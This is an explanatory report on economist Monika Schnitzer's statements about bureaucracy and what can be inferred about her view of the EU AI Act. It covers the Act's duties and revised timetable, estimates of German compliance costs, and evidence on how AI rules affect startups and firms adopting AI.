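# Monika Schnitzer on the EU AI Act and the economic costs of regulating AI

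## Schnitzer's role, the AI Act, and what she has said on the record

Monika Schnitzer is a German economist at LMU Munich. Since 2022 she has chaired the German Council of Economic Experts, a five-member panel that advises the federal government. She argues that Germany and the EU need rules but make them far too laborious to follow. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Schnitzer has talked at length about regulation and quite often about AI, but there is no known remark by her about the Act itself. Readers can only infer her view of it from her general argument about rules, so it matters which statements are really hers.

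### Her posts

Schnitzer holds the chair of comparative economic research at LMU Munich, where she has taught since 1996, and works mainly on industrial economics and international trade. From 2011 to 2019 she was deputy chair of the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the German government on innovation policy. She joined the Council in 2020 and two years later became the first woman to chair it. She still chairs it. In November 2026 the news site FinanzNachrichten.de introduced her as chair in *Schnitzer warnt vor Schuldenquote von fast 100 Prozent bis 2040* (2026), a report on her warning about public debt.

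Germany set up the Council in 1963, and the press often calls its members the *Wirtschaftsweisen*, or economic sages. The federal government nominates them, and the federal president appoints them for five years. By custom, the employers' associations and the trade unions each choose one member. The Council publishes an annual report by mid-November, and the government has eight weeks to respond publicly. Schnitzer handed the 2025/26 edition to Chancellor Friedrich Merz, as LMU ECON reported in *Annual Report 2025/26 of the German Council of Economic Experts* (2025). The Council cannot make or block rules, though it can embarrass a government.

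The Council's members do not have to agree, and the law that governs it lets a minority set out its own view in the report. Some disagreements have gone to court. Wolfgang Stützel resigned in 1968 after the other members rejected his minority view on exchange rates, and an arbitration court later found that they had violated his rights. In 2024 Veronika Grimm sued her four colleagues, including Schnitzer, over transparency rules they had adopted against her will.

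As chair of the German Council of Economic Experts, Schnitzer also co-leads the Franco-German Council of Economic Experts with the chair of the French national council, who in 2025 was Xavier Jaravel. The joint council was founded in 2019 and advises both governments on questions they share.

### What the AI Act requires

In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis describe the Act as the first legally binding "horizontal" regulation of AI, meaning it applies across all industries. They see it partly as a European reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms.

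A firm's duties under the Act depend mostly on what the AI is for. The Act bans a few practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Some are safety components in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as lifts. Others serve purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including sifting job applications, judging creditworthiness and assessing students. A system on that list can be exempt from the high-risk label if it does only a narrow preparatory job, unless it profiles people.

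Take a startup that sells software for ranking job applicants. The startup is the "provider", and before it can sell anything it has to:

- run a risk-management process and check that its training data are relevant and representative enough;
- write technical documentation and instructions for use;
- build in automatic logs and a way for a person to oversee the system and override it;
- test the software for accuracy, robustness and security;
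- set up a quality-management system covering all of this.

It then checks for itself whether the system complies (software used for hiring needs no outside auditor), signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the software's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The engineering company that buys the software is a "deployer", the Act's word for anyone who uses an AI system professionally. It has fewer duties than a provider. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell both its workforce and the applicants that it uses such a system. But if the company puts its own name on the software or modifies it substantially, it becomes a provider, with the full set of duties. A firm that only wanted to adopt someone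 else's AI can easily do this without noticing.

Chatbots and generated images fall under lighter transparency rules. People must be able to learn that they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated content must be recognisable to humans and software, for instance through a watermark, as Bergt explained in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Most AI in everyday business use, such as spam filters, falls into neither group.

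The Act handles general-purpose models separately, because nobody can say in advance what a large language model will be used for. Their providers must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers directly.

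Small firms get some relief. Companies with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover may file simplified technical documentation. They also get priority access, normally free, to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test a product under supervision and with eased or clarified rules. When an outside body has to check a system, its fee must reflect the firm's size. The AI Office is supposed to supply templates. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a small firm's fine is capped at the lower figure. Research and development before a product reaches the market is largely exempt, and so is some open-source software, as long as it is not high-risk.

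The reliefs make paperwork and access cheaper, but they don't remove the core duties. The applicant-ranking startup still needs risk management, data checks and human oversight, whatever its size.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the schedule in its *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), arguing that the technical standards firms needed in order to comply were late. The European Parliament dealt with the proposal at its June 2026 session, and the Council of the European Union circulated the outcome as *Ergebnis der ersten Lesung des Europäischen Parlaments* (2026). The resulting EU regulation, *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus. It also amends the EU's machinery regulation,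 which matters a good deal to German industry but was not mentioned in the title of the Commission's proposal.

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
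| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and Germany missed the deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dates from 22 July 2026 and makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, the central supervisor. Pappelbaum argues in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that this shifts attention from the rules to their enforcement.

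The high-risk duties, the most expensive part of the Act, do not yet apply to any firm. Companies may already be spending money to prepare, but any figure for what the duties cost in operation is a forecast, including any from Schnitzer.

### What she has said, and in whose name

A limited search of German-language sources found no remark in which Schnitzer names the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus or the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. One may well exist elsewhere, such as in a podcast or an English-language talk. Her statements on AI and on regulation come from texts that differ considerably in authority.

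Her fullest statement in her own voice is an interview with Corinne Flick, founder of the Convoco foundation. The weekly magazine Focus published it in 2025 as *Die Bürokratie kostet uns Milliarden* ("Bureaucracy costs us billions"). They mostly discuss German administration (what reporting duties cost, why rules pile up, and how to simplify them), and AI comes up twice.

The first time, Flick asked her almost directly about AI rules. He said AI and climate protection both seemed to call for more regulation, and asked whether that contradicted cutting bureaucracy. Schnitzer replied that rules are necessary and that the question is how complex they are and how much work it takes to meet them. She said the state should avoid micromanagement, and gave the carbon price as an example of a simple rule that steers behaviour without reaching into every detail. She gave no example for AI, and it is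 hard to guess what hers would be. A carbon price works because emissions, unlike the harms a hiring algorithm might do, are a single measurable quantity.

When AI came up again at the end, Schnitzer said she was counting on it to speed up administrative work, and that data protection and liability should not stand in the way more than necessary. This is the closest she comes to the AI Act's subject matter. The Act regulates neither data protection nor liability directly, although its duties on data and documentation overlap with data protection in practice.

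In the interview, Schnitzer also mentioned an EU proposal to reduce information duties across a whole range of topics, but she did not say which proposal she meant. The interview appeared in the same month as the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus. However, the Commission had already put forward other simplification packages that year, including one on sustainability reporting, which fits "information duties" at least as well. The remark is therefore no evidence that she supported postponing the AI rules.

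She returned to AI in May 2026 in comments to the dts news agency, available in an English rewrite, osna.fm's *Expert Urges Political Focus Beyond Debate for Economic Future*. She complained that politicians argued a lot about fuel discounts and hardly ever about AI. She wanted them to address where the data centres would come from, whether Germany could develop its own models, and who would supply the energy. She did not mention regulation among these questions, though the Digital Omnibus was then going through the EU's institutions. This suggests that computing capacity is her main worry about AI, though a short agency item is weak evidence of anyone's priorities.

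*Boosting Productivity and Growth* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2025), the Franco-German statement of August 2025, is only partly Schnitzer's work. Its six signatories, who wrote it for a joint meeting of the French and German cabinets, were Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics two months later, Antonin Bergeaud and Jaravel from the French council, Clemens Fuest of the ifo Institute, and Ulrike Malmendier and Schnitzer from the German council. Schnitzer also helped coordinate the series of five memos to which the statement belonged, so she did more than sign it. But all six negotiated the text, and outsiders cannot tell who cared about which sentence.

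The economists devoted a chapter to AI. They wanted a Franco-German computing campus with more than 100,000 advanced chips by 2027, a joint AI Security Institute to protect models from theft, and programmes to help smaller companies adopt the technology. Their only comment on rules in that chapter was that firms should be able to test ideas "in real-world conditions under flexible regulatory frameworks". That sounds like the AI Act's sandboxes, though they did not mention them. In a separate chapter on red tape, they called for abolishing regulations whose costs exceed their benefits, and gave two EU laws as examples, one on sustainability reporting and one on energy efficiency. They did not name the AI Act, although it was already a familiar target. Since the two laws were only examples, the omission is weak evidence that the economists approved of the Act, but nobody can cite the statement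 as a call to repeal or weaken it.

The Council's reports are collective. The German Council of Economic Experts' *Creating new prospects for tomorrow* (2025), the summary of the 2025/26 annual report, includes a heading on the "comprehensive reduction of excessive bureaucracy". An undated press release, *Strengthening potential output through investment and innovation*, lists AI among the technologies that can lift long-term growth. Schnitzer often presents such work in person, as she did before about 200 guests in Mannheim in December 2025, where she stressed innovation and investment, as ZEW reported in *Germany Must Not Squander Opportunities* (2025). The newest report, the Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft's *Jahresgutachten 2026/27* (2026), is also collective. If Schnitzer has not recorded a dissent from a passage, it is fair to assume that she found it acceptable, but less safe to quote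 it as her opinion.

Schnitzer's name appears in one document that addresses the AI Act in detail, a June 2024 letter from the academic advisory board of the federal economics ministry. The board was worried that European AI suppliers would lose more ground. The last page lists her under "dormant memberships", with Grimm, her colleague on the Council, and Claudia Buch, whom the board identified as vice-president of the Bundesbank. Their memberships were probably dormant because members step back while they hold another public office. Schnitzer was not an active member when the board wrote the letter, so its criticisms of the Act are not hers.

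## What bureaucracy costs German firms and how EU rules add to it

Schnitzer usually cites three figures for the cost of German bureaucracy. In the Focus interview she said that the direct costs come to €65 billion a year, or 1.5% of GDP, and that firms spend more than a billion working hours a year on the requirements. All three match *Bürokratiekosten senken* (2025), a chapter in the spring 2025 report of the Council (Sachverständigenrat in German). The figures are solid, but they measure something much narrower than "bureaucracy" and do not include the AI Act.

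### What the €65 billion counts

The figure comes from the Federal Statistical Office, which estimates what firms spend on information duties, meaning obligations under federal law to record, store or report something. It breaks each duty into recurring tasks, such as filling in a form, and asks firms how much time and material each task takes. It then multiplies the cost of a task by how often a firm does it and by the number of firms affected. Staff costs make up about 76% of the total.

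The method seems to work reasonably well. Researchers surveyed 3,000 employers about one duty, documenting working hours under the minimum wage law, and found that it took 11.2 million hours a year, compared with the 10.3 million the office had estimated.

Most of the cost comes from ordinary paperwork. Federal law contained 12,142 information duties in March 2025, and ten of them caused 51.1% of the cost. Issuing invoices costs firms €5.0 billion a year, general bookkeeping €4.9 billion and storing invoices €3.7 billion. The Sachverständigenrat points out that firms need some of these records for their own purposes. Simplifying the rules therefore could not save the whole €65 billion.

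At the same time, the figure leaves out a great deal:

- the cost of state and municipal rules;
- the one-off cost of adapting to a new duty;
- in most cases, the fees of auditors and lawyers;
- time lost waiting for permits, and investments that firms drop because of the trouble involved;
- EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The office counts EU law only when a German law has carried it over.

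The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it falls under the last of these. It would be excluded anyway, because the €65 billion figure is based on the law as of 31 March 2025, before the high-risk duties applied and more than a year before Germany passed its implementing law. Even a full count of information duties would leave out much of what the Act requires, such as testing hiring software for accuracy, which is a compliance cost but not paperwork.

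The GDPR is largely missing for the same reason. This is a serious gap, because German firms named data protection as the most burdensome area of law in *Firmenbefragung zum Thema Bürokratie in Deutschland*, a survey by Demmelhuber, Dörr and colleagues. That ranking is based on the 437 firms whose answers the Council reports.

The same firms attributed only about a third of their requirements to the federal level. The Council used this share to scale up the official figure of €65 billion, arriving at €193 billion a year for all levels of government and 4.9% of all hours worked. The calculation is very rough because it assumes that a requirement costs the same whoever imposed it and relies on managers' impressions of where rules come from. A manager may well attribute a duty to the EU when it is in a German law that carries out an EU directive. The €65 billion already includes that duty, so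 the scaled-up figure would then count it twice.

Whether the burden is growing depends on the measure. The office's cost index, which excludes general wage growth, fell by about three points between 2012 and 2024. Over roughly the same period, the number of duties rose by a fifth, the cost in euros rose from €50.4 billion to €65.0 billion, and the hours rose from 886 million to 1,019 million. In a survey by the German Economic Institute, IW (2026), 55% of firms reported a noticeable increase over three years and another quarter reported a slight one. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 73% had created new jobs to cope.

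In a report for the cabinet meeting of 15 July, the federal government put the relief from measures it had set in motion at about €9.8 billion a year (Bundesregierung, 2026). That sum covers both bureaucracy costs and other compliance costs, so it can't simply be subtracted from the €65 billion.

### Where Germany stands

Schnitzer places Germany in the middle internationally, behind the Scandinavian countries. The Council's chapter supports this with an index built from the World Bank's *Doing Business* data on building permits, property registration, tax returns and customs paperwork. Germany does slightly better than France and Spain and much worse than Sweden and Denmark. It is weak on taxes and property. According to the index's makers, a German firm spends 218 hours a year on tax returns, compared with 122 for a Swedish firm, and registering property takes six steps in Germany and one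 in Sweden.

Starting a company is harder still. The World Bank ranked Germany 125th of 190 countries for ease of starting a business in 2020. In Estonia a founder can do everything on one website, and the authorities process the application within five working days. A German founder has to deal with a notary, a court, a trade office and a tax office, and the median wait for entry in the commercial register alone was 35 days in 2021.

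These comparisons are getting old, and the World Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data. They also cover mostly national procedures, so a country could do well on all of them and still enforce EU technology law badly.

### What it does to firms and to growth

Paperwork can also change firms' decisions, and the Council calls the resulting loss of output an indirect cost. In the survey by Demmelhuber and colleagues, 63% of firms said bureaucracy reduced their investment. Firms have an obvious reason to say so, so evidence on their behaviour is more useful.

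Tomasi and colleagues (2023) studied firms entering and leaving markets in 22 European economies. They estimated that shortening administrative procedures from Italy's level to Norway's would raise market entries by 6.4% and exits by 5.4%. More exits count as a gain because workers and capital move to better firms. Alesina and colleagues (2005) studied investment in OECD countries, which averaged about 6% of the capital stock a year. They estimated that lowering barriers to entry from a high to a low level (third quartile to first) would add 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points to that rate in the long run. But their barriers include the substance of regulation as well as the paperwork, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of paperwork alone.

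Bureaucracy also costs small firms a larger share of their turnover, because much of the cost is fixed. Icks and Weicht (2022) put bureaucracy costs at about 1% of turnover for a firm with 3,500 employees and about 3% for one with 125. Their study was qualitative, so these figures are illustrations more than national averages.

The quality of public administration also seems to matter. Amoroso and colleagues (2024) found that European regions under strict product regulation have fewer fast-growing firms, except where the regional administration is good. If that holds for AI, the same EU rules could cost a firm more in one region than in another.

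Estimates for the economy as a whole vary widely. Djankov and colleagues (2006) compared 135 countries and found that those with the best business rules grew 2.3 percentage points a year faster than those with the worst. The Council rightly calls this a correlation, since countries with good rules tend to have good courts and schools as well.

Pellegrino and Zheng (2024) arrived at a much lower figure. They fitted an economic model to survey answers from nearly 15,000 firms in seven European countries, and estimated that bureaucratic obstacles that make capital more expensive lower German output by 0.17% of GDP, or about €7 billion a year. The figure for France was 3.9%, mainly because so many French firms named rules as a major obstacle. The model excludes other costs, such as those of founding a company, so the German figure probably understates the whole burden.

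### The ifo estimate of €146 billion

Oliver Falck, Yuchen Mo Guo and Christian Pfaffl of the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, arrived at a much higher number. Their *Entgangene Wirtschaftsleistung durch hohen Bürokratieaufwand* estimates that Germany lost an average of €146 billion of output a year between 2015 and 2022 because it did not reform its bureaucracy.

They built the index described above and looked for sudden, large drops in it. They counted the biggest 1% of all yearly declines as a fundamental reform, which gave them 27 reforming countries, among them France in 2006 and Poland in 2012. Then they compared GDP per head in those countries with GDP per head in the rest, before and after, using a standard equation:

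log GDP per head = country effect + year effect + β × reform + error

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries such as Sweden and Chad, and the year effect accounts for whatever hits all countries at once. With both removed, β is the average gain associated with a reform. The simplest version gave 3.7%. Because countries reformed at different times, which can distort that version, the economists also ran three newer ones and chose the lowest of those three results, 4.6%. The gain was 1.6% in the first year and grew to 8.3% after ten years.

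To estimate the cost in euros, they assumed that Germany had made reforms in 2015 large enough to catch up with Sweden. GDP per head would then have been €1,766 a year higher on average, or €146 billion for the whole population.

The comparison is careful, and reformers and non-reformers were on similar paths in the four years before a reform. But a government that overhauls its administration often changes other things in the same years, such as taxes or labour law, and the estimated effect of less bureaucracy would include the effects of those changes. The 4.6% is also an average over very different countries, and Germany may not be typical. The bureaucracy data end in 2020, and the authors assumed nothing changed over the next two years. The Munich chamber of commerce, whose members would benefit from less paperwork, commissioned the work.

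In its press release, ifo Institut (2024) compared the €146 billion with the official €65 billion and concluded that total costs were more than twice the direct costs. This comparison is misleading. The €65 billion is what firms spend on federal paperwork, including bookkeeping that no reform would abolish. The €146 billion is what Germany might have gained by becoming as efficient as Sweden, where firms also have to keep books. The difference between the two figures is therefore not a measure of the indirect costs.

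Schnitzer did not use the €146 billion figure in the interview. The Franco-German statement she co-signed cites the ifo work, but only for the claim that less red tape can have a significant effect on growth. The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't settle whether the effect is closer to 0.2% of GDP or 5%, and none of these estimates separates out rules on AI.

### Why rules multiply

In the Focus interview, Schnitzer offered several explanations for why the bureaucratic burden keeps growing even though it is so unpopular. None of them is specific to Germany's current government.

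One source of bureaucracy is what Schnitzer called the "democratic reaction trap", in which politicians respond to an uproar with new rules on the environment, data or workers' rights. Another is the wish to be fair in every individual case, which leads lawmakers to add details to a general law until it covers everyone's circumstances. The Council's example is the German tax allowance for commuters, which has special provisions for people who drive, people with two homes and people whose employer provides the transport.

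She also blamed interest groups that want to make it harder for outsiders to compete with them, and German federalism, which adds state and municipal rules to the federal ones. A builder may face different standards in each state. She said firms also create some of the work themselves by trying to rule out every mistake in advance.

Schnitzer gave no data for any of this, and it is hard to say how much each cause contributes. As an explanation, the wish for fairness fits the AI Act quite well. The Act exempts narrow preparatory tasks unless they involve profiling, which is reasonable, but a small firm may still need a lawyer to find out whether it qualifies.

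The Council adds that new technology needs new law, a cause that matters particularly for AI. Even a decision to permit a technology can add legal text. When Germany allowed e-scooters on its roads, it had to write one new ordinance and amend two others.

### What the EU adds, and what Germany adds to that

Schnitzer thinks EU rules are well meant, because common standards make it easier to trade across borders. Some rules apply directly, but Germany has to write others into its own law, and she said Germans are good at making those a little more complicated or stricter. This is usually called gold-plating.

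EU law consists mainly of directives, which set requirements that each member state writes into national law, and regulations, which apply as they stand. Between 2019 and 2024, about 70% of the acts passed under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure were regulations, according to the Sachverständigenrat. Firms attribute almost 35% of their requirements to the EU. More than half of firms, and over 60% of small firms, report bad or very bad experiences with EU rules. But firms are about as unhappy with federal rules, so the surveys don't show that EU rules are worse.

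The Council's example of gold-plating is Germany's supply chain act, which requires large companies to check their suppliers for human rights abuses and covers more firms than the corresponding EU directive. The example is awkward because Germany passed the act in 2021, three years before the directive existed, and the directive as adopted was stricter in other ways, with higher fines and civil liability.

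The act does show how a rule for large companies reaches small ones. Officially it costs about 4,800 companies some €3,150 each per year. But those companies send questionnaires to their suppliers, and the official figure doesn't include the suppliers' work. In one survey, about 48% of firms with up to 49 employees said that the act affected them indirectly.

Schnitzer's complaint about gold-plating mostly doesn't apply to the AI Act, because the Act is a regulation. Germany cannot lengthen the list of high-risk uses or require more technical documentation from a startup that sells hiring software. It can still add to the burden through its implementing law and the way its authorities enforce the Act.

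The GDPR, also a regulation, shows how this can happen. In 2012 the European Commission expected a single set of rules to save firms up to €2.3 billion a year. But the GDPR lets member states add their own rules in some areas, and Germany divided the supervision of private firms among state authorities, so two subsidiaries of the same company can get different answers to the same question in different states.

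With AI, Germany has at least avoided part of that mistake by making the Bundesnetzagentur the central supervisor. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so it is unknown how strictly the agency will interpret them. The Act also lets member states set stricter rules than its own to protect employees when employers use AI. German law already entitles a works council to bring in an expert when it has to assess an AI system. This rule is older than the Act, so it is not gold-plating, but the engineering company that buys the hiring software has to deal with both.

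### Grimm's dissent

Veronika Grimm rejected the chapter's whole approach. The majority, which included Schnitzer, had taken each law's aims as given and asked how firms and authorities could meet them at the lowest cost. They argued that economists usually can't choose between competing aims without making value judgments.

Grimm replied that the rules themselves are the problem. Their number and complexity have grown for two decades, and in her view the cost of following them rises faster than their number. Digital forms don't help much if the state keeps adding duties. She also warned that overstretched authorities can't enforce the rules that matter. She wrote that good advice has to identify which rules should go.

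She argued that the EU applies the precautionary principle too widely and restricts technologies such as AI before anyone has shown that they do harm, while the United States tends to accept risks first and manage them later. The majority said only that ambiguous requirements, such as those on using AI, can create legal uncertainty and slow adoption.

For the hiring software, the majority would ask how the startup can document and register its system with as little effort as possible, while Grimm would also ask whether such software belongs on the high-risk list at all. The IW survey gives her some support, since firms blamed the number of rules and their complexity equally. But firms in Denmark and Sweden face much less paperwork in the areas the index covers, even though they are under the same EU regulations, so administration clearly matters a good deal.

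The two sides partly agree. The majority also thought lawmakers should question rules with high costs and doubtful effects, and expected noticeable relief from abolishing the German supply chain act. Three months later Schnitzer signed the Franco-German statement, in which Aghion and colleagues called Europe's regulatory burdens "excessive both in terms of quantity and quality". They also called for scrapping rules whose costs exceed their benefits, which is close to Grimm's position.

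Critics say that the EU's directive on corporate sustainability reporting costs companies a lot and does little for the environment or society, the economists wrote. They objected that the Energy Efficiency Directive tells companies in detail how to monitor their energy use, although energy prices already give them a reason to save. They also objected that it obliges Germany to cut consumption by 22% from its 2023 level, whether or not the energy is clean. Because both laws are directives, Germany can make them stricter when it writes them into national law. It cannot do this with the core duties of the AI Act.

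## Whether AI rules burden startups and slow adoption

Critics of the AI Act usually claim that it burdens startups that develop AI and discourages other firms from using it. Schnitzer's remarks on founders and on AI lend some support to both claims, although she was talking about bureaucracy in general. The two claims need separate evidence, because a rule that is expensive for a startup could still make its customers more willing to buy.

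### Fixed costs and founders

The argument that AI rules burden startups rests mainly on fixed costs. Suppose a firm has to spend €200,000 on documentation, testing and quality management before it can sell hiring software. That is 10% of turnover for a startup with a turnover of €2 million, but only 0.01% for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. The large company may pay some of these costs more than once if it sells several AI systems, but even ten times the amount would be only 0.1% of its turnover. The startup also has to pay before it earns anything from the software.

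Schnitzer told Focus that young founders want to develop a product and build a business, and that very few of them know how to deal with the authorities. She said startups do especially well if someone on the founding team does know. She cited no study, and founders who know the procedures may also have more business experience, which could explain their success. She was also talking about the official steps for starting a company, and knowing how the commercial register works does not help anyone test an algorithm for accuracy. But in both cases a small team has to learn or buy expertise that a large company already has in its legal department.

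The size of the fixed cost is unclear. Before it proposed the Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that the high-risk requirements would cost a provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The researchers who prepared the figures put the cost of a quality-management system much higher, at roughly €190,000 to €330,000 for a firm that had none. The burden therefore depends a lot on what a firm already has in place, and a young startup usually has very little. These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they were forecasts for a draft that did not yet include the duties for general-purpose models.

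A more recent study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups in autumn 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The researchers picked participants for variety, so the study is good evidence of what kinds of problems firms have, but no evidence of how common or expensive those problems are.

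Small firms described something like a fixed cost. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, said that a startup in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer on the first day, along with its technical chief. At Tiplu, a medical software company, the head of compliance and a developer had spent about a year and a half working out what the Act meant for the company.

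Maria Zerhusen is head of research at Empion, a human resources company and the one most similar to the applicant-ranking startup among those interviewed. She called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said that Empion had always regarded documentation as good engineering. She also said that compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies because the Act was about a thousand pages long. It has 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal. Her two statements are compatible if Empion is unusually well prepared, but her page count is a reason to remember that many of the interviewees would benefit from lighter rules.

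Zerhusen also complained that firms that take the Act seriously spend money on it now, while others ignore it because no authority is checking. Weaker rules would reduce the disadvantage to firms that comply, but so would earlier and more even enforcement.

Firms in regulated industries already do much of the work the Act requires. The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with what German banking supervision already requires, and objected to documenting the same things twice. If supervisors accepted one set of documents for both purposes, the extra cost could be quite small. This would not help a startup in an unregulated field, which has no such documents to reuse.

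Some economists worry more about competition than about paperwork. In *The AI Act Shouldn’t Stifle the Market Dynamics*, Achim Wambach feared that the Act could become a barrier to entry for smaller companies, as he thinks financial regulation did for fintechs. Wambach is president of the research institute ZEW and sits on the economics ministry's advisory board. The board's letter of June 2024, which Schnitzer did not help write, also warned that innovative new AI suppliers might not emerge in Europe.

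The board considered the Act's exemptions for research and open-source software too narrow, partly because the research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It saw open-source products as the most realistic option for European suppliers, especially those that adapt an existing model to a particular field. The board did not estimate how much business these suppliers would lose because of the Act, but it suggested collecting data on their market share for the Commission's evaluation of the Act. That data would be useful, but their share could also fall for other reasons, such as a lack of computing power.

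The figures on startups are mixed so far. They come from *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), by the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), Schnitzer's former panel. In February 2025 the company database Crunchbase listed 1,980 AI companies in Germany, more than in any other EU country, and 21,719 in the United States. Relative to population, Germany had little more than a third as many as the United States. But 31.3% of the German companies were less than five years old, almost the same share as in the United States (32.9%), which suggests that Germans were still founding AI companies at a healthy rate. The count was taken before nearly all of the Act's duties applied, so it can't show their effect.

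EFI named two great obstacles for startups. The first was the fragmented European market, where rules differ from country to country. The second was a German tax rule that can make employees pay tax on their startup shares before they receive any money for them. EFI did not name the AI Act as one of the two.

### When a firm decides to use AI

A firm that only wants to use AI faces a different calculation. It will adopt a system if

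gain > compliance cost + (probability of a claim × size of the claim)

Suppose an AI system would save an engineering company €50,000 a year. Complying with the rules costs €20,000, and there is a 1% risk that someone successfully sues the company for €2 million, which adds an expected cost of €20,000. The company gains €10,000, so it buys the system. If the risk doubles to 2%, the expected liability rises to €40,000 and the company would lose €10,000, so it doesn't buy. Doubling the compliance cost instead would lead to the same loss. These numbers are invented too, but they show why firms may care about legal risk at least as much as about paperwork.

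Speaking to Focus about AI, data protection and liability, Schnitzer said she expected a large gain from using AI to speed up processes, but wondered whether people would be allowed to use it that way. She also mentioned rules that firms set themselves and that no change to the AI Act would remove, such as requiring a second person to check everything. She thinks such rules are not always needed.

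Her point about liability is the hardest to assess. If the law capped claims at €1 million, the engineering company with the 2% risk would be €10,000 ahead again and would buy the system. But the harm would be just as large, and the victim would bear half of it. If the full harm is counted, the system costs €60,000 a year and brings in €50,000, so the company would be right not to buy it. Liability is useful because it makes firms take such harm into account. Schnitzer asked only that liability be limited to what is necessary, and she did not say how much is necessary. Such a limit would not belong in the AI Act, and the EU has withdrawn its planned separate directive on AI liability.

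The evidence on data protection is better. EFI reports that legal concerns about the GDPR delayed large models from German research by several months. The researchers eventually released them under a licence that excludes commercial use. Meanwhile, American companies sell models in Europe that they trained without following the GDPR's requirements, which EFI considers almost absurd. It wants to reverse the GDPR's principle for generative AI, so that developers may use data as long as they don't misuse them.

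Wambach sees less need to change the law because he thinks it already leaves enough leeway. He thinks Germany's 16 data protection authorities should look harder for solutions and rely less on prohibitions. Schnitzer's remark that Germany should not overdo data protection fits both views.

Most of this concerns the GDPR and model developers, so it is weak evidence that the AI Act stops firms from using AI. But both laws apply when a firm tests for bias. To find out whether hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group, a startup needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, told Hacker and colleagues that its members lack clear guidance on how to satisfy both laws.

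### Who uses AI and who holds back

AI use in Germany is growing fast. According to Eurostat figures in the report by EFI, 11.6% of German firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, and 26.0% did in 2025. Large firms use it far more than small ones:

| Employees | Germany, 2025 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| 50 to 249 | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| 250 or more | 57.0% | 55.0% |

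A fixed cost of compliance could explain the gap between large and small firms. But large firms also have more data, more specialists and more tasks where AI could be useful, so they would probably be ahead even without regulation.

Comparing countries is more informative. In 2025, 42.0% of firms used AI in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35.0% in Sweden. EU law alone cannot explain why Germany is behind them, since it applies to all four. National enforcement, skills or the mix of industries could be part of the explanation. We can't tell from this comparison whether all of these countries would use more AI without the Act. The rapid growth doesn't prove that the Act is harmless either, because the high-risk duties had not started. Eurostat also counts a firm that uses a simple chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its processes around AI agents.

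Several companies told Hacker and colleagues that their customers were hesitant about AI. One interviewee, Carsten Kraus, said that a corporation like Daimler has people to check compliance, while smaller clients are often completely unsure what they are allowed to do. Tiplu had seen tenders that required a product to meet all legal requirements that might apply now or in the future, which no supplier can safely promise. Some customers preferred large software companies because they assumed these were more likely to comply, which hurts startups even when their products meet every requirement.

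It is hard to say how much business companies lose because of this. Zerhusen said that many users were afraid to deploy AI, but that Empion was not losing deals over it because it had learned how to answer their concerns. Reassuring customers takes time and money, though this is a much less serious problem than losing them.

Much of the hesitation may concern uses that the Act barely regulates. In 2021 the European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. An engineering company that uses AI to draft emails or forecast demand has few duties under the Act. If it holds back for fear of the high-risk rules, it has misunderstood the Act, and clear guidance would help more than another amendment. But the boundaries between risk categories are unclear in places. One consultant in the study could not tell whether a product was prohibited, high-risk or low-risk,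 although the answer affects the product's whole development budget.

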